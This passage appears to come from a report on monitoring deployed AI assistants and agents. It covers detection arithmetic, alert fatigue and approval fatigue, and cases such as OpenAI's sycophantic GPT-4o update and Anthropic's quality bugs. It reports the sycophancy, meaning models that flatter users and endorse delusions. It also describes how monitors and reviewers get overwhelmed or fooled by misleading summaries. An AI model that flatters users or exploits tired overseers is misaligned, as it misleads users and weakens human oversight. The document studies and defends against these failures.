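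Podkopaev and Ramdas's test could run on a shop's chat assistant if people or a second model graded a representative sample of its answers. The test's guarantee would then apply to the grades, whether or not they were right. The shop would also have to track which conversations it was grading. If the assistant started passing more of the difficult questions to staff, its graded accuracy would rise even if it had not become better at answering them.

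## Can harm be seen in time?

The case for alerting on impact depends on operators learning about harm soon enough to prevent more of it. A website's operator can learn within seconds that the site is returning errors, but the operator of an AI system may have to wait for an outcome, for a complaint, or for staff to check enough answers to tell a real rise in errors from chance.

### Outcomes that arrive late

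Suppose that on 1 March the shop's assistant starts giving the incorrect sixty-day deadline for returns. A customer who buys shoes that day finds out in April at the earliest, when the shop refuses to take them back. If a tenth of the assistant's million daily answers state the deadline, it will have given the wrong one about three million times by then.

Reviewers who have the returns policy in front of them would notice the error on the first day, because about 100 of their 1,000 conversations would contain it. Checking answers can replace waiting for outcomes whenever the right answer is already written down, but no document can tell reviewers whether a loan applicant will repay. Rao and colleagues quote research that describes correct answers after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

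### Few users complain

Complaints can arrive sooner than outcomes, but most users don't make any. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese AI assistant and found 65 clicks on the dislike button (0.16%), 199 complaints in words and 10,337 repeated requests. The repeated requests are ambiguous, since a user may repeat one because the answer was bad or because she wants a second version.

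Suppose the shop's customers click dislike equally rarely, in 1,600 of a million conversations a day, and 100 of those clicks concern seriously wrong answers. If the share of wrong answers rises from 0.5% to 0.7%, the daily clicks rise to 1,640. That increase of 40 is about as much as the count varies from day to day by chance. The shop would need about eight days of clicks to be fairly sure of the rise, even if nothing else changed how often customers clicked dislike.

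Operators can learn how more users reacted by reading their next messages than by relying on ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, the developers rated only 0.6% of some 36,000 exchanges. A language model then judged the mood of each message that followed an answer, and found a positive or negative one in about 8% of exchanges. When two of the researchers labelled 150 messages, their labels matched the model's in 75% of cases. Developers who sent more negative messages were slightly less likely to be using the assistant a few weeks later.

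*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports even more feedback of this kind, in 454 of 1,000 conversations from one public collection and 485 of 1,000 from another. But the user had written more than once in all of these conversations. A customer who asks one question, reads "sixty days" and leaves gives the shop no such feedback to analyse. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that negative feedback often comes late in a conversation and that positive feedback is rare.

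The users who complain are not typical either. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people don't report problems if reporting is too much work or they don't know they can. *Feedback by Design* (2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people, identified barriers that kept even experienced users of chat assistants from giving good feedback.

Some dissatisfied users change their behaviour instead. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues at Apple (2023) found that unhelpful answers led users of an intelligent assistant to delay their next requests or make fewer of them. They also report that users learned to limit and reword their requests to suit the assistant. This can make a failing system look better. If the shop's customers stop asking about materials because the answers are poor, the overall share of bad answers falls.

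### Harm that users like

Users sometimes give harmful answers good ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude. Users rated conversations that had the potential to distort their view of reality, their value judgements or their actions more favourably than the average conversation.

In conversations where the distortion had actually happened, ratings were still above average when it affected a user's view of reality, but well below average when it affected value judgements or actions. An alert on falling ratings might catch some of this harm after it has happened, but it could miss users who have come to believe something false, because they may be pleased with the assistant that persuaded them.

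Nam and colleagues' mood scores have the same weakness. The researchers point out that a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer she doesn't understand, or satisfied with one that is subtly wrong.

### How long a small rise takes to detect

An operator can avoid relying on users by checking a random sample of answers, but small changes then take a long time to detect. Suppose the shop knows that 0.5% of its assistant's conversations normally contain a seriously wrong answer, and the rate rises to 0.7%. The shop wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed, counting apparent falls as well as rises. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of conversations it has to check is:

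n = (1.96 × √(0.005 × 0.995) + 0.84 × √(0.007 × 0.993))² ÷ (0.007 − 0.005)² ≈ 10,800

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square roots measure how much results vary by chance. At the normal rate, 10,800 conversations contain about 54 bad ones, give or take seven, so the shop should suspect a rise only if it finds 69 or more. At the higher rate, it would expect 76 and find at least 69 about four times in five.

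Checking 10,800 conversations takes the shop's reviewers eleven days. Larger rises are much quicker to detect:

| Rate rises from 0.5% to | Conversations to check | Time at 1,000 a day | Extra bad conversations in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 41,300 | 41 days | 41,000 |
| 0.7% | 10,800 | 11 days | 22,000 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 2 days | 10,000 |
| 2% | 300 | 7 hours | 4,500 |

The last column shows that a small fault can do more harm before anyone detects it than a large one.

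The table assumes that the shop tests once, after the stated time. If it tests every day, it gets the extra false alarms that Podkopaev and Ramdas warned about. Feng and colleagues use CUSUM (cumulative sum), which allows for repeated testing. For every past date, the shop would calculate how far the number of bad conversations since then exceeds the expected number. It would raise an alert when the largest excess passes a limit. A serious fault triggers an alert within days and a slight one takes longer, but good months before the fault don't offset the excess after it. In their hospital simulation, Feng and colleagues set the limit to give a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

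### Faster checking

The shop's assistant has 10,800 conversations every 16 minutes, so most of the eleven days is spent waiting for reviewers. A language model could grade conversations much faster, but its mistakes can cancel out the gain.

Hong and colleagues had 26 models classify 2,000 conversations, half good and half bad, as judged by the user's reaction. All 26 were too positive. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, identified 89.1% of the good conversations but only 61.5% of the bad ones. DeepSeek V3 identified 11.6% of the bad ones. A model the researchers trained on users' reactions identified 72.4% of the bad conversations, but it also marked 17.9% of the good ones as bad.

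If the shop's grader made mistakes as often as Opus 4.7 did in this test, it would mark 11.15% of conversations as bad in normal times and 11.25% after the rise to 0.7%. Detecting this difference would take about 760,000 grades, or 15 days at 50,000 conversations a day, which is longer than the human reviewers need. A grader that caught 80% of bad conversations and wrongly marked only 1% of good ones would need about 45,000 grades, or less than a day.

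The shop's grader will probably do better than Opus 4.7 did, because its task is easier. It can look up the deadline in the returns policy, whereas many of the bad conversations in *UXBench* were long-winded or tactless rather than wrong. But the shop should measure the grader's mistakes, especially how often it marks a good answer as bad, before relying on its speed.

If the shop is introducing a new model version, it can also give that version to some customers and compare the error rates of the old and new versions. This takes more checking, because chance now affects both rates. To distinguish 0.5% from 0.7%, reviewers would have to check about 23,400 conversations from each version, which would take 47 days at 1,000 a day in total. But the comparison rules out explanations such as the January rise in returns, which affects both versions equally.

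Giving the new version to only 1% of customers also limits the harm. It then produces 20 extra bad conversations a day, or 940 in 47 days. If everyone gets it at once, the shop has 22,000 extra bad conversations in the eleven days its reviewers take to detect the rise. The shop can save time by running both versions on the same stored questions and checking only the answers that differ.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

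In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version of the model generally did well on the company's fixed tests. A small number of users who tried it also seemed to like it when OpenAI compared their ratings, their preferences between answers and their usage. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable figures, and it chose to release the update.

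The testers' unease was the first signal. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It then watched usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Engineers changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about another day. By then there had been widespread reports of excessive flattery, and even of support for "outright delusions and destructive ideas", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

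Three days is quick compared with the shop's eleven, but people noticed this fault because it was conspicuous. An alert on falling user ratings probably would not have fired, because users in the trial had liked the new version. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes probably made the model more agreeable. Once a company trains a model to earn good ratings, those ratings are no longer an independent check on it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the blogger Willison quotes OpenAI's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

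Comparing the two versions would have been more useful. OpenAI could have prepared questions from users who were plainly wrong or planning something harmful, and set an alert to hold the release if the new version agreed with these users more often than the old one did. The company has since said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release based on testers' impressions, even when the figures look good.

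### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's infrastructure bugs of 2025 lasted much longer. The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long texts. Two more began in late August, including the one that inserted Thai and Chinese characters. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished deploying the fix on its own platform on 16 September, six weeks after the first bug began.

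In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. A small share of requests can affect many people if each person makes many. If the share had stayed at its initial 0.8%, someone who started 45 separate sessions would still have had a 30% chance of encountering the bug. Some users were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

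Users' complaints were the first signal, but Anthropic took weeks to open an investigation. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, and some users had no trouble, so the reports didn't point to one cause. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Willison remarks in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, which gives a company some reason to wait.

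Anthropic's evaluations didn't settle the matter either. Averages are bad at revealing a fault that affects only a small share of conversations. Suppose 0.8% of the shop's conversations go to faulty servers, where 10.5% of them are bad instead of the usual 0.5%. The overall rate rises only to 0.58%, and the reviewers would need 64 days to detect the increase. If they sort the same reviews by server, they will have about 30 conversations from the faulty servers after four days, and two bad ones would be enough to raise suspicion.

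Anthropic's plan to run quality tests continuously on its production systems would help most if Anthropic reported the results separately for each type of server. An alert on the cause might have been even faster. Ordinary requests were not supposed to go to the long-text servers, so the number that did should have been close to zero. An alert on that number could have fired on 5 August, before any user had complained.

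### Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026, three separate changes to Claude Code again led to weeks of complaints for Anthropic. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users described very different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on. Complaints were again the first signal. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use reproduced the problems.

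On 4 March, Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default amount of reasoning because long pauses had made the program appear frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but the company underestimated how much users would mind the worse results. It reversed the change after 34 days. An alert on how many users switched back to the old setting would have been misleading, because most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the choice more visible. If the company had first given the new default to half its users, it could have compared complaints from the two groups.

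The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to delete old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting reasoning at every later step, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed the bug 15 days after the release.

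This bug was visible in the infrastructure metrics. Deleting the reasoning stopped the servers from reusing text they had already processed, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Engineers can count such failed reuses within seconds. An alert comparing the count for resumed sessions before and after the release might have fired the same day, although it would not have shown that answers were getting worse.

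The third change was an instruction to keep replies short, which Anthropic added on 16 April and withdrew four days later. If the company had run the broader evaluation before the release, an alert on the 3% drop would have shortened this delay. It now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions.

A similar case may have occurred in May. aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (2026), a web article of uncertain reliability, reports that two bugs made GPT-5.5 worse in OpenAI's coding tool Codex for 48 hours. The article relies on a social media post by the head of Codex and doesn't explain how OpenAI detected the bugs.

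### Which harms impact alerts catch

Impact alerts work best when harm is common and someone can recognise it at once. For the shop, the results would be roughly as follows:

| Harm | Example | What an impact alert can do |
|---|---|---|
| Common and easy to check | A tenth of answers give the wrong deadline | Fire within hours |
| A small rise in errors | Bad conversations go from 0.5% to 0.7% | Fire after eleven days, or within a day with a good automatic grader |
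| Limited to a small group | One server gives bad answers | Fire in days if the team sorts results by server, otherwise in months |
| Apparent only later | Recommended shoes fall apart after six months | Fire after six months |
| Pleasing to the user | The assistant tells everyone that the most expensive shoes suit them | Not fire if it relies on ratings |
| Suffered by outsiders | Someone uses the assistant to write fraudulent letters | Rarely fire |
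| Rare and permanent | An agent deletes the only copy of a customer's records | Fire too late |

The companies' cases probably make impact alerts look worse than they are. A company has little reason to publish a long account of a fault that an alert caught in ten minutes, so in most published cases monitoring failed. The right cause alert is also easy to name once the cause is known. Anthropic could have counted misrouted requests, but before August it would have had to choose that count from thousands of others, any of which could also have raised false alarms.

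## How many alerts people can handle

Each count that Anthropic might have watched would have taken up some of somebody's limited attention. Alert fatigue has several causes, which are easy to confuse. People may lack the time to read their alerts, no longer believe them, dismiss familiar ones out of habit, or overlook a real problem because they almost never see one. A team should find out which of these it faces, because fixing one may not fix another. Adding an engineer to the rota, for example, gives everyone more time but doesn't restore their trust in the alerts.

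### More alerts than time

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, reports that the control screens gave operators no overview of the process and that the excessive number of alarms made their response less effective. In its full investigation, the regulator counted 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to work through even if every alarm was correct.

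Industrial guidance now sets limits on alarm rates. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users, sets an acceptable average of one alarm every ten minutes for one operator. The American standard ISA-18.2 gives a similar figure of about 150 a day. It defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and Milford Haven had 250 in that time.

These limits suit operators who can deal with most alarms in a few minutes, but an engineer who has to find out why the shop's assistant is giving wrong answers may need hours. Ewaschuk found that he could respond urgently to a page only a few times a day. Google's book on running large services allows at most two incidents per twelve-hour shift, because handling one, including the follow-up, takes about six hours.

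Hospitals and clinics have better data on how people respond as alerts increase. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. Their software showed them almost 1.3 million reminders, for example that a patient was due for a vaccine. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. The number of patients they saw made no difference.

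If the additional reminders cause this drop, they can reduce the total number of reminders a clinician acts on. Suppose she gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With four reminders she would accept 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and with five she would accept 0.49 per visit.

But the study compared clinicians with one another and did not add reminders as an experiment. It also couldn't show which reminders clinicians were wrong to ignore, and many are ignored for good reason. Ancker and colleagues mention an influential review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share clinicians override.

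### Distrust after false alarms

People also learn from experience which alerts to believe. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied security operations centres, whose staff watch computer networks for intrusions. The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently raised alarms when nothing had happened, and two disagreed.

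The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. Most of these alarms were what another analyst called "benign triggers", meaning that the tool had correctly found what it was looking for, but there was an innocent explanation. One centre had a customer that sold a type of table called a "drop table", which is also a command for deleting part of a database. Every sale set off an alarm about a database attack. The centre couldn't turn the alarm off, because a real attack might look the same.

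Analysts spend as much time checking a benign trigger as a malfunction, and benign triggers also lead them to believe that the alarm is usually wrong. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that such scepticism may have contributed to the theft of customers' card details from the retailer Target in 2013. Target's new security tool detected the malicious software, and staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to a second team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target's security staff had also disabled the tool's ability to delete malicious files automatically. Most centres avoid automatic responses because false alarms have made them distrust their tools.

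An earlier study found that security analysts did not consider false alarms a significant problem. Its findings may differ from those of Alahmadi and colleagues partly because analysts may not all count benign triggers as false alarms. Senior managers also helped select the people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed, so the interviewees' views may not be typical.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from devices worn by patients. The effects were mostly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in four. In response to false alarms, some hospital staff ignored alarms that could have indicated a patient was getting worse, and some switched alarms off.

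### Dismissing repeats

About a quarter of the reminders in Ancker and colleagues' study were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Clinicians who saw a larger share of repeats tended to accept fewer reminders, with a 10% lower chance of acceptance for every five percentage points. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode the repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% if they had accepted the first one. They may have overridden repeats out of habit, or because the patient still didn't want the vaccine.

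The evidence is mixed on whether people also respond less to an alert the longer it has been in use, as researchers often assume. Ancker and colleagues studied six newly introduced reminders and found that responses peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. That was probably because clinicians had started seeing more patients who had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and in a randomised trial, doctors' response rate to alerts about patients who might be suitable for a medical study fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

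The evidence against repeating an alert about the same case is therefore stronger than the evidence that people respond less to an alert the longer it has been in use. Changing the alert's colour or wording may not help much if the engineer has already investigated the issue and decided not to act.

### Missing what is rare

Even someone with plenty of time and no false alarms may miss a problem that hardly ever occurs. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner.

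These percentages probably don't apply to AI monitoring, because reading an agent's log is a different task from spotting a hammer. But a reviewer who has closed 500 harmless alerts about the shop's agent has a similar reason to stop reading the next one early.

The problem may not show up in her accuracy. If only one alert in 500 is real, she could close all 500 unread, miss the real one, and still be right 99.8% of the time.

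### Approving an agent's requests

Many agents ask the user's permission before they run a command or change a file. These requests are alerts because the user has to respond to them, and users can tire of them as they do of other alerts, which is called approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

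In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful with these requests over time, clicking through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites similar findings from before AI agents, when people accepted consent forms by habit because the forms looked like others they had seen. It adds that requests from agents can be harder to judge, because the action may not include the information a user needs. For example, whether reading a customer's address is harmless depends on what the agent does with it next.

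*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to the trouble in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes called "YOLO mode", because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt lacked the information the user needed to decide. For example, a prompt may show a short command that starts a script but not what the script will do. Some reports involved both automatic approval and uninformative prompts.

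These figures describe reports of trouble, so they don't measure how often users approve requests carelessly. A high approval rate wouldn't measure that either, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a user who reads every one carefully will still approve about 97%. A better measure is the share of harmful requests that users approve, but this is hard to obtain from ordinary use because harmful requests are rare.

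People can also approve more actions because they supervise differently. Measurements by Anthropic, which the *Singapore Consensus* cites, suggest that experienced users use automatic approval more often than others but also interrupt their agents more often. They may be watching the work as a whole and intervening when something looks wrong. Someone supervising this way could still miss a harmful action that takes only a second.

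*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that requesting approval more often can make an agent less safe. It compares two monitors for the same programming agent. With the first, the user receives five requests and reads each one carefully. With the second, she receives hundreds, and by the three-hundredth she is approving everything, including a malicious action. The safest number of requests is therefore fewer than one per action, but finding it requires knowing how quickly a particular person tires.

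### How far this applies to AI safety teams

AI companies differ from refineries and clinics. A doctor receives reminders during other work. For an AI company's safety reviewer, reviewing alerts is the job, but each alert may require reading a long record of an agent's actions. Security centres are a closer comparison because their staff also review alerts all day and face people who try to make harmful activity look ordinary. Safety teams probably face the same shortage of time and problem with rare cases, but there isn't good reason to expect a 30% drop for each additional alert.

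Few studies have directly measured how many alerts safety teams can handle. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers who looked after machine-learning models. The engineers described alert fatigue from noisy checks on incoming data, and said some engineers ignored most alerts. But the interviews took place before chat assistants and agents were common, and the engineers were not looking for misuse or sabotage. Rao and colleagues (2026) mention alert fatigue only in connection with asking users for feedback. They also cite a concern that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring, but this is a prediction rather than a measurement.

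A team can measure how well it reviews alerts by adding test cases to the queue. The shop could record ten sessions in which an agent leaks invented customer data and mix them with a month's real alerts. If the reviewers catch six, the team can estimate that they would miss roughly four in ten real leaks. Airports test luggage screeners this way with images of weapons. The test cases also make leaks less rare in the queue, which may keep reviewers reading for longer.

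### Ways to reduce the load

**Every alert should have an owner and a written response.** One lesson that IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, draws from Milford Haven is to document what operators should do about each alarm. At the shop, whoever proposes an alert would have to write down who will receive it and what that person should do. If she can't think of anything, the alert isn't actionable, and she learns this before it wakes anybody. Ewaschuk preferred a few notes to a long flow chart. The notes would cover what the alert means and what the team currently knows about it. He also warned against sending alerts to a mailing list, where people soon learn to ignore them. The advice is sensible, but neither source measures its effect.

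**Software can group duplicates.** The shop's moved folder may cause thousands of empty searches, which should produce one ticket with a count. A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back. Ancker and colleagues think reducing repeats is a promising remedy, though they did not test it. When different teams' alerts duplicate each other, software can use traces to route a single page instead, as Mineiro's Adaptive Paging does. Grouping can hide a second fault that begins while the first ticket is open, so the software should notify the engineer again if a new topic or server is affected.

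**Teams can suppress alerts during known events.** One security centre investigated a huge amount of unusual network traffic and found that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. A shared calendar of releases, maintenance and sales would prevent some of these investigations. The shop could silence its alert on the number of questions about returns in January, but should set the silence to end automatically. It should keep the alert on wrong answers running, since giving customers the wrong deadline is no less harmful in January.

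**A cap on pages should lead to repairs.** If the shop allows two pages per shift, it can't discard the third, which may be the most serious. When the average exceeds two, engineers should put off other work until they have fixed the faults or removed the alerts responsible. Otherwise, the cap won't reduce the number of pages. Google's figure of six hours per incident is a reason for the limit, but it isn't evidence that people perform better when they stay within it.

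**Teams should delete alerts that never lead to action.** Ewaschuk recommended reviewing all pages weekly, and considered "I looked, nothing was wrong" a strong sign that the page should be deleted. There is some evidence for deletion. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists accepted 7% of alerts before the hospital retired irrelevant ones and 14% afterwards. But the rate could double even if the pharmacists paid no more attention than before. If they accept seven of 100 alerts and the hospital deletes 50 that they always override, they will accept seven of the remaining 50, which is 14%. The deletion would still have saved them time. The fall in false alerts at Zalando after it pruned its alerts is open to the same doubt.

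**Sandboxes can remove the need for many permission prompts.** A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer where an agent may act freely because it can't damage anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The figure doesn't show whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully, and a sandbox protects them only if it is set up correctly.

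**Another model can sort the alerts before people see them.** OpenAI does this when its classifiers pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. In medicine, some systems learn which alerts each doctor tends to accept and hide the rest. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that this was feasible in single-site studies, but that is weak evidence that hiding alerts is safe.

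Training a sorting model on people's past responses is risky because tired people produce misleading examples. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than trust. A model trained on them could learn to hide the requests that people had stopped reading. The shop should instead train the model on cases that somebody has investigated properly. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Google DeepMind expects attackers to try to tire reviewers out or show them summaries that look harmless. A sorting model would help against a flood of alerts, but a misleading summary could cause it to make mistakes too.

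### Does pruning remove the alert that matters?

Deleting an alert is risky because it can be useless for years and then prevent a disaster, such as a leak of every customer's records. Someone who deletes it saves a few minutes a week but takes the blame if the leak happens. Under similar pressure, security analysts who work for outside customers told Alahmadi and colleagues that they report almost anything suspicious to those customers because they fear looking incompetent or being fined.

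People who favour fewer alerts reply that an alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. Target, for example, had the right alarm but still lost the card details. Ewaschuk thought too much monitoring was harder to fix than too little, and advised engineers to err on the side of removing noisy alerts.

Which side is right depends on how much more attention reviewers give the remaining alerts. Suppose the shop's tired reviewers act on 60% of the real problems that raise an alert, and would act on 90% if they had fewer alerts to read. The shop then catches more problems after pruning as long as it loses fewer than a third of the alerts about real problems. If the reviewers would act on only 65%, it would have to lose fewer than one in 13 of those alerts.

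This calculation treats all problems as equally serious. The shop should therefore judge an alert about leaked or deleted records separately, even if it is almost always false, and try to make it more accurate before considering removing it. For other alerts, the shop can stop the notifications but keep recording the condition, and have staff check a random sample each month. This safeguard is limited, because even if 100 sampled cases all turn out to be harmless, as many as 3% of all such cases could still be real problems.

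### What the message should contain

Reducing the number of alerts leaves more time for each, but a badly written message can waste it. Suppose somebody moves the shop's returns folder at 14:03, and from 14:05 the assistant gets 15% of its answers wrong. A poor alert might read:

> WARNING: retrieval_empty_ratio = 0.40 > 0.06 (assistant-prod-3)

The engineer can't tell from this whether any customer is affected, when the problem began or what she should do. She may also have seen the same line last week, when it meant nothing. A better page, sent at 14:34, would read:

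> **The assistant is giving customers wrong answers, mostly about returns**
>
> **Impact:** Since 14:05, 151 of 1,007 graded answers have been wrong (15%; the target is at most 0.5%). At this rate, about 6,250 conversations an hour are affected. Three examples are attached.
>
> **Probable cause:** The share of document searches that found nothing rose from 2% to 40% at 14:05. The content team moved the returns-policy folder at 14:03.
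>
> **First step:** Move the folder back. If you can't, send questions about returns to staff and page the content team.
>
> **Check:** The share of empty searches should fall to about 2% within ten minutes.
>
> **Owner:** On-call engineer for the assistant. Notes on this alert: "Wrong answers", updated 12 September.

The page begins with the harm because that is the reason she was paged. The examples let her confirm within a minute that the answers are wrong and that the automatic grader hasn't made a mistake. The analysts in Alahmadi and colleagues' study complained about alarms that gave no explanation and lacked context about the customer's business, and the time of the folder move provides both. The page lists the cause as "probable" because two events a couple of minutes apart may be unrelated. If moving the folder back doesn't help, the check in the fifth line will quickly show her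 that she needs to look elsewhere.

A permission request needs the same information in less space. "Allow cleanup.py to run?" names a script that the user would have to open and read, and a dangerous request in this form looks just like the previous fifty. "Permanently delete 1,240 customer records? There is no backup" describes the effect and makes clear that she can't undo it. When the software can't predict what a script will do, it should tell the user.

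## Where to set the threshold

Even a well-written alert wastes its reader's time if nothing is wrong. How often that happens depends largely on the threshold, the reading or score above which software raises the alert. A lower threshold catches more real problems but also produces more false alerts. A team can derive burn-rate thresholds from an error budget, but it has no such budget for harm that should never happen. For that kind of harm, it has to weigh false alerts against missed cases directly.

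### Why alerts about rare harm are mostly false

Suppose 10 of the shop's 1,000,000 daily conversations are dangerous, for instance because they help somebody commit fraud. The shop's detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, so each day it flags 9 or 10 of the dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one alert in 1,050 is real. People who expect most of these alerts to be real are committing the base-rate fallacy, because they overlook how rare the harm is.

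Axelsson (1999) applied this to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector caught all 20, its false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and he expected that nobody would take them seriously. Sensitivity mattered much less. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, lowering sensitivity from 100% to 70% reduced the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%.

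Axelsson guessed the number of intrusions, but the argument holds as long as they are rare. For half of the shop's alerts to be real, its detector would also need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000.

The same arithmetic makes conversations without an alert look reassuring. A conversation picked at random is 99.999% likely to be harmless, and one the detector has cleared is 99.99995% likely to be. The second figure is high mainly because harmful conversations are rare, so a vendor who advertises it tells buyers almost nothing about the detector.

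A monitor's false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per session. Suppose a monitor checks each action of the shop's agent and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If a session has 200 actions and the errors are independent, the monitor will flag about 18% of harmless sessions. A team comparing two monitors should therefore convert their rates to the same unit, preferably alerts per day.

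### Adding a second check

A second check on the flagged conversations helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It keeps 8 or 9 of the dangerous conversations and 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones, so the shop now gets about 109 alerts a day, of which about one in 13 is real. Together, the two checks have a sensitivity of 85.5% (95% × 90%) and a false positive rate of 0.01% (1% × 1%).

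*Agentic Security* (2026) describes this with likelihood ratios. A check's likelihood ratio is its sensitivity divided by its false positive rate, and each alert multiplies the odds of real harm by that ratio. The shop's checks have ratios of 95 and 90, which multiply to 8,550. The odds that a conversation is dangerous start at 1 to 100,000 and, when both checks alert, rise to 8,550 to 100,000, or about 1 to 12.

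The ratios multiply only if the checks err independently. If a customer asks how thieves use stolen cards because she wants to protect her own, both checks may flag her question because of the same words. *Agentic Security* warns that two judges from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs, even with different prompts. If the shop's second check repeated the first one's verdict in a fifth of cases, it would keep about 2,080 false alerts instead of 100, and if it did so in every case, it would remove none.

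The paper recommends a second check that differs in some important way, such as a model from another company, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Anthropic's detectors for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It compared a probe, which calculates a score from the numbers inside the main model as it answers, with two classifiers built from language models. The probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with one classifier gave better results than combining the two classifiers.

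### When an alert is worth a review

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes two ways to go wrong when intruders are rare. Acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. A team can find a level in between by comparing costs. Let c be the cost of a needless review, m the cost of missing a real case, and p the probability that the case is real. If staff review the case, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c, because the review is needless only if the case is harmless. If they don't, it is p × m. Reviewing is therefore cheaper when:

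p > c ÷ (c + m)

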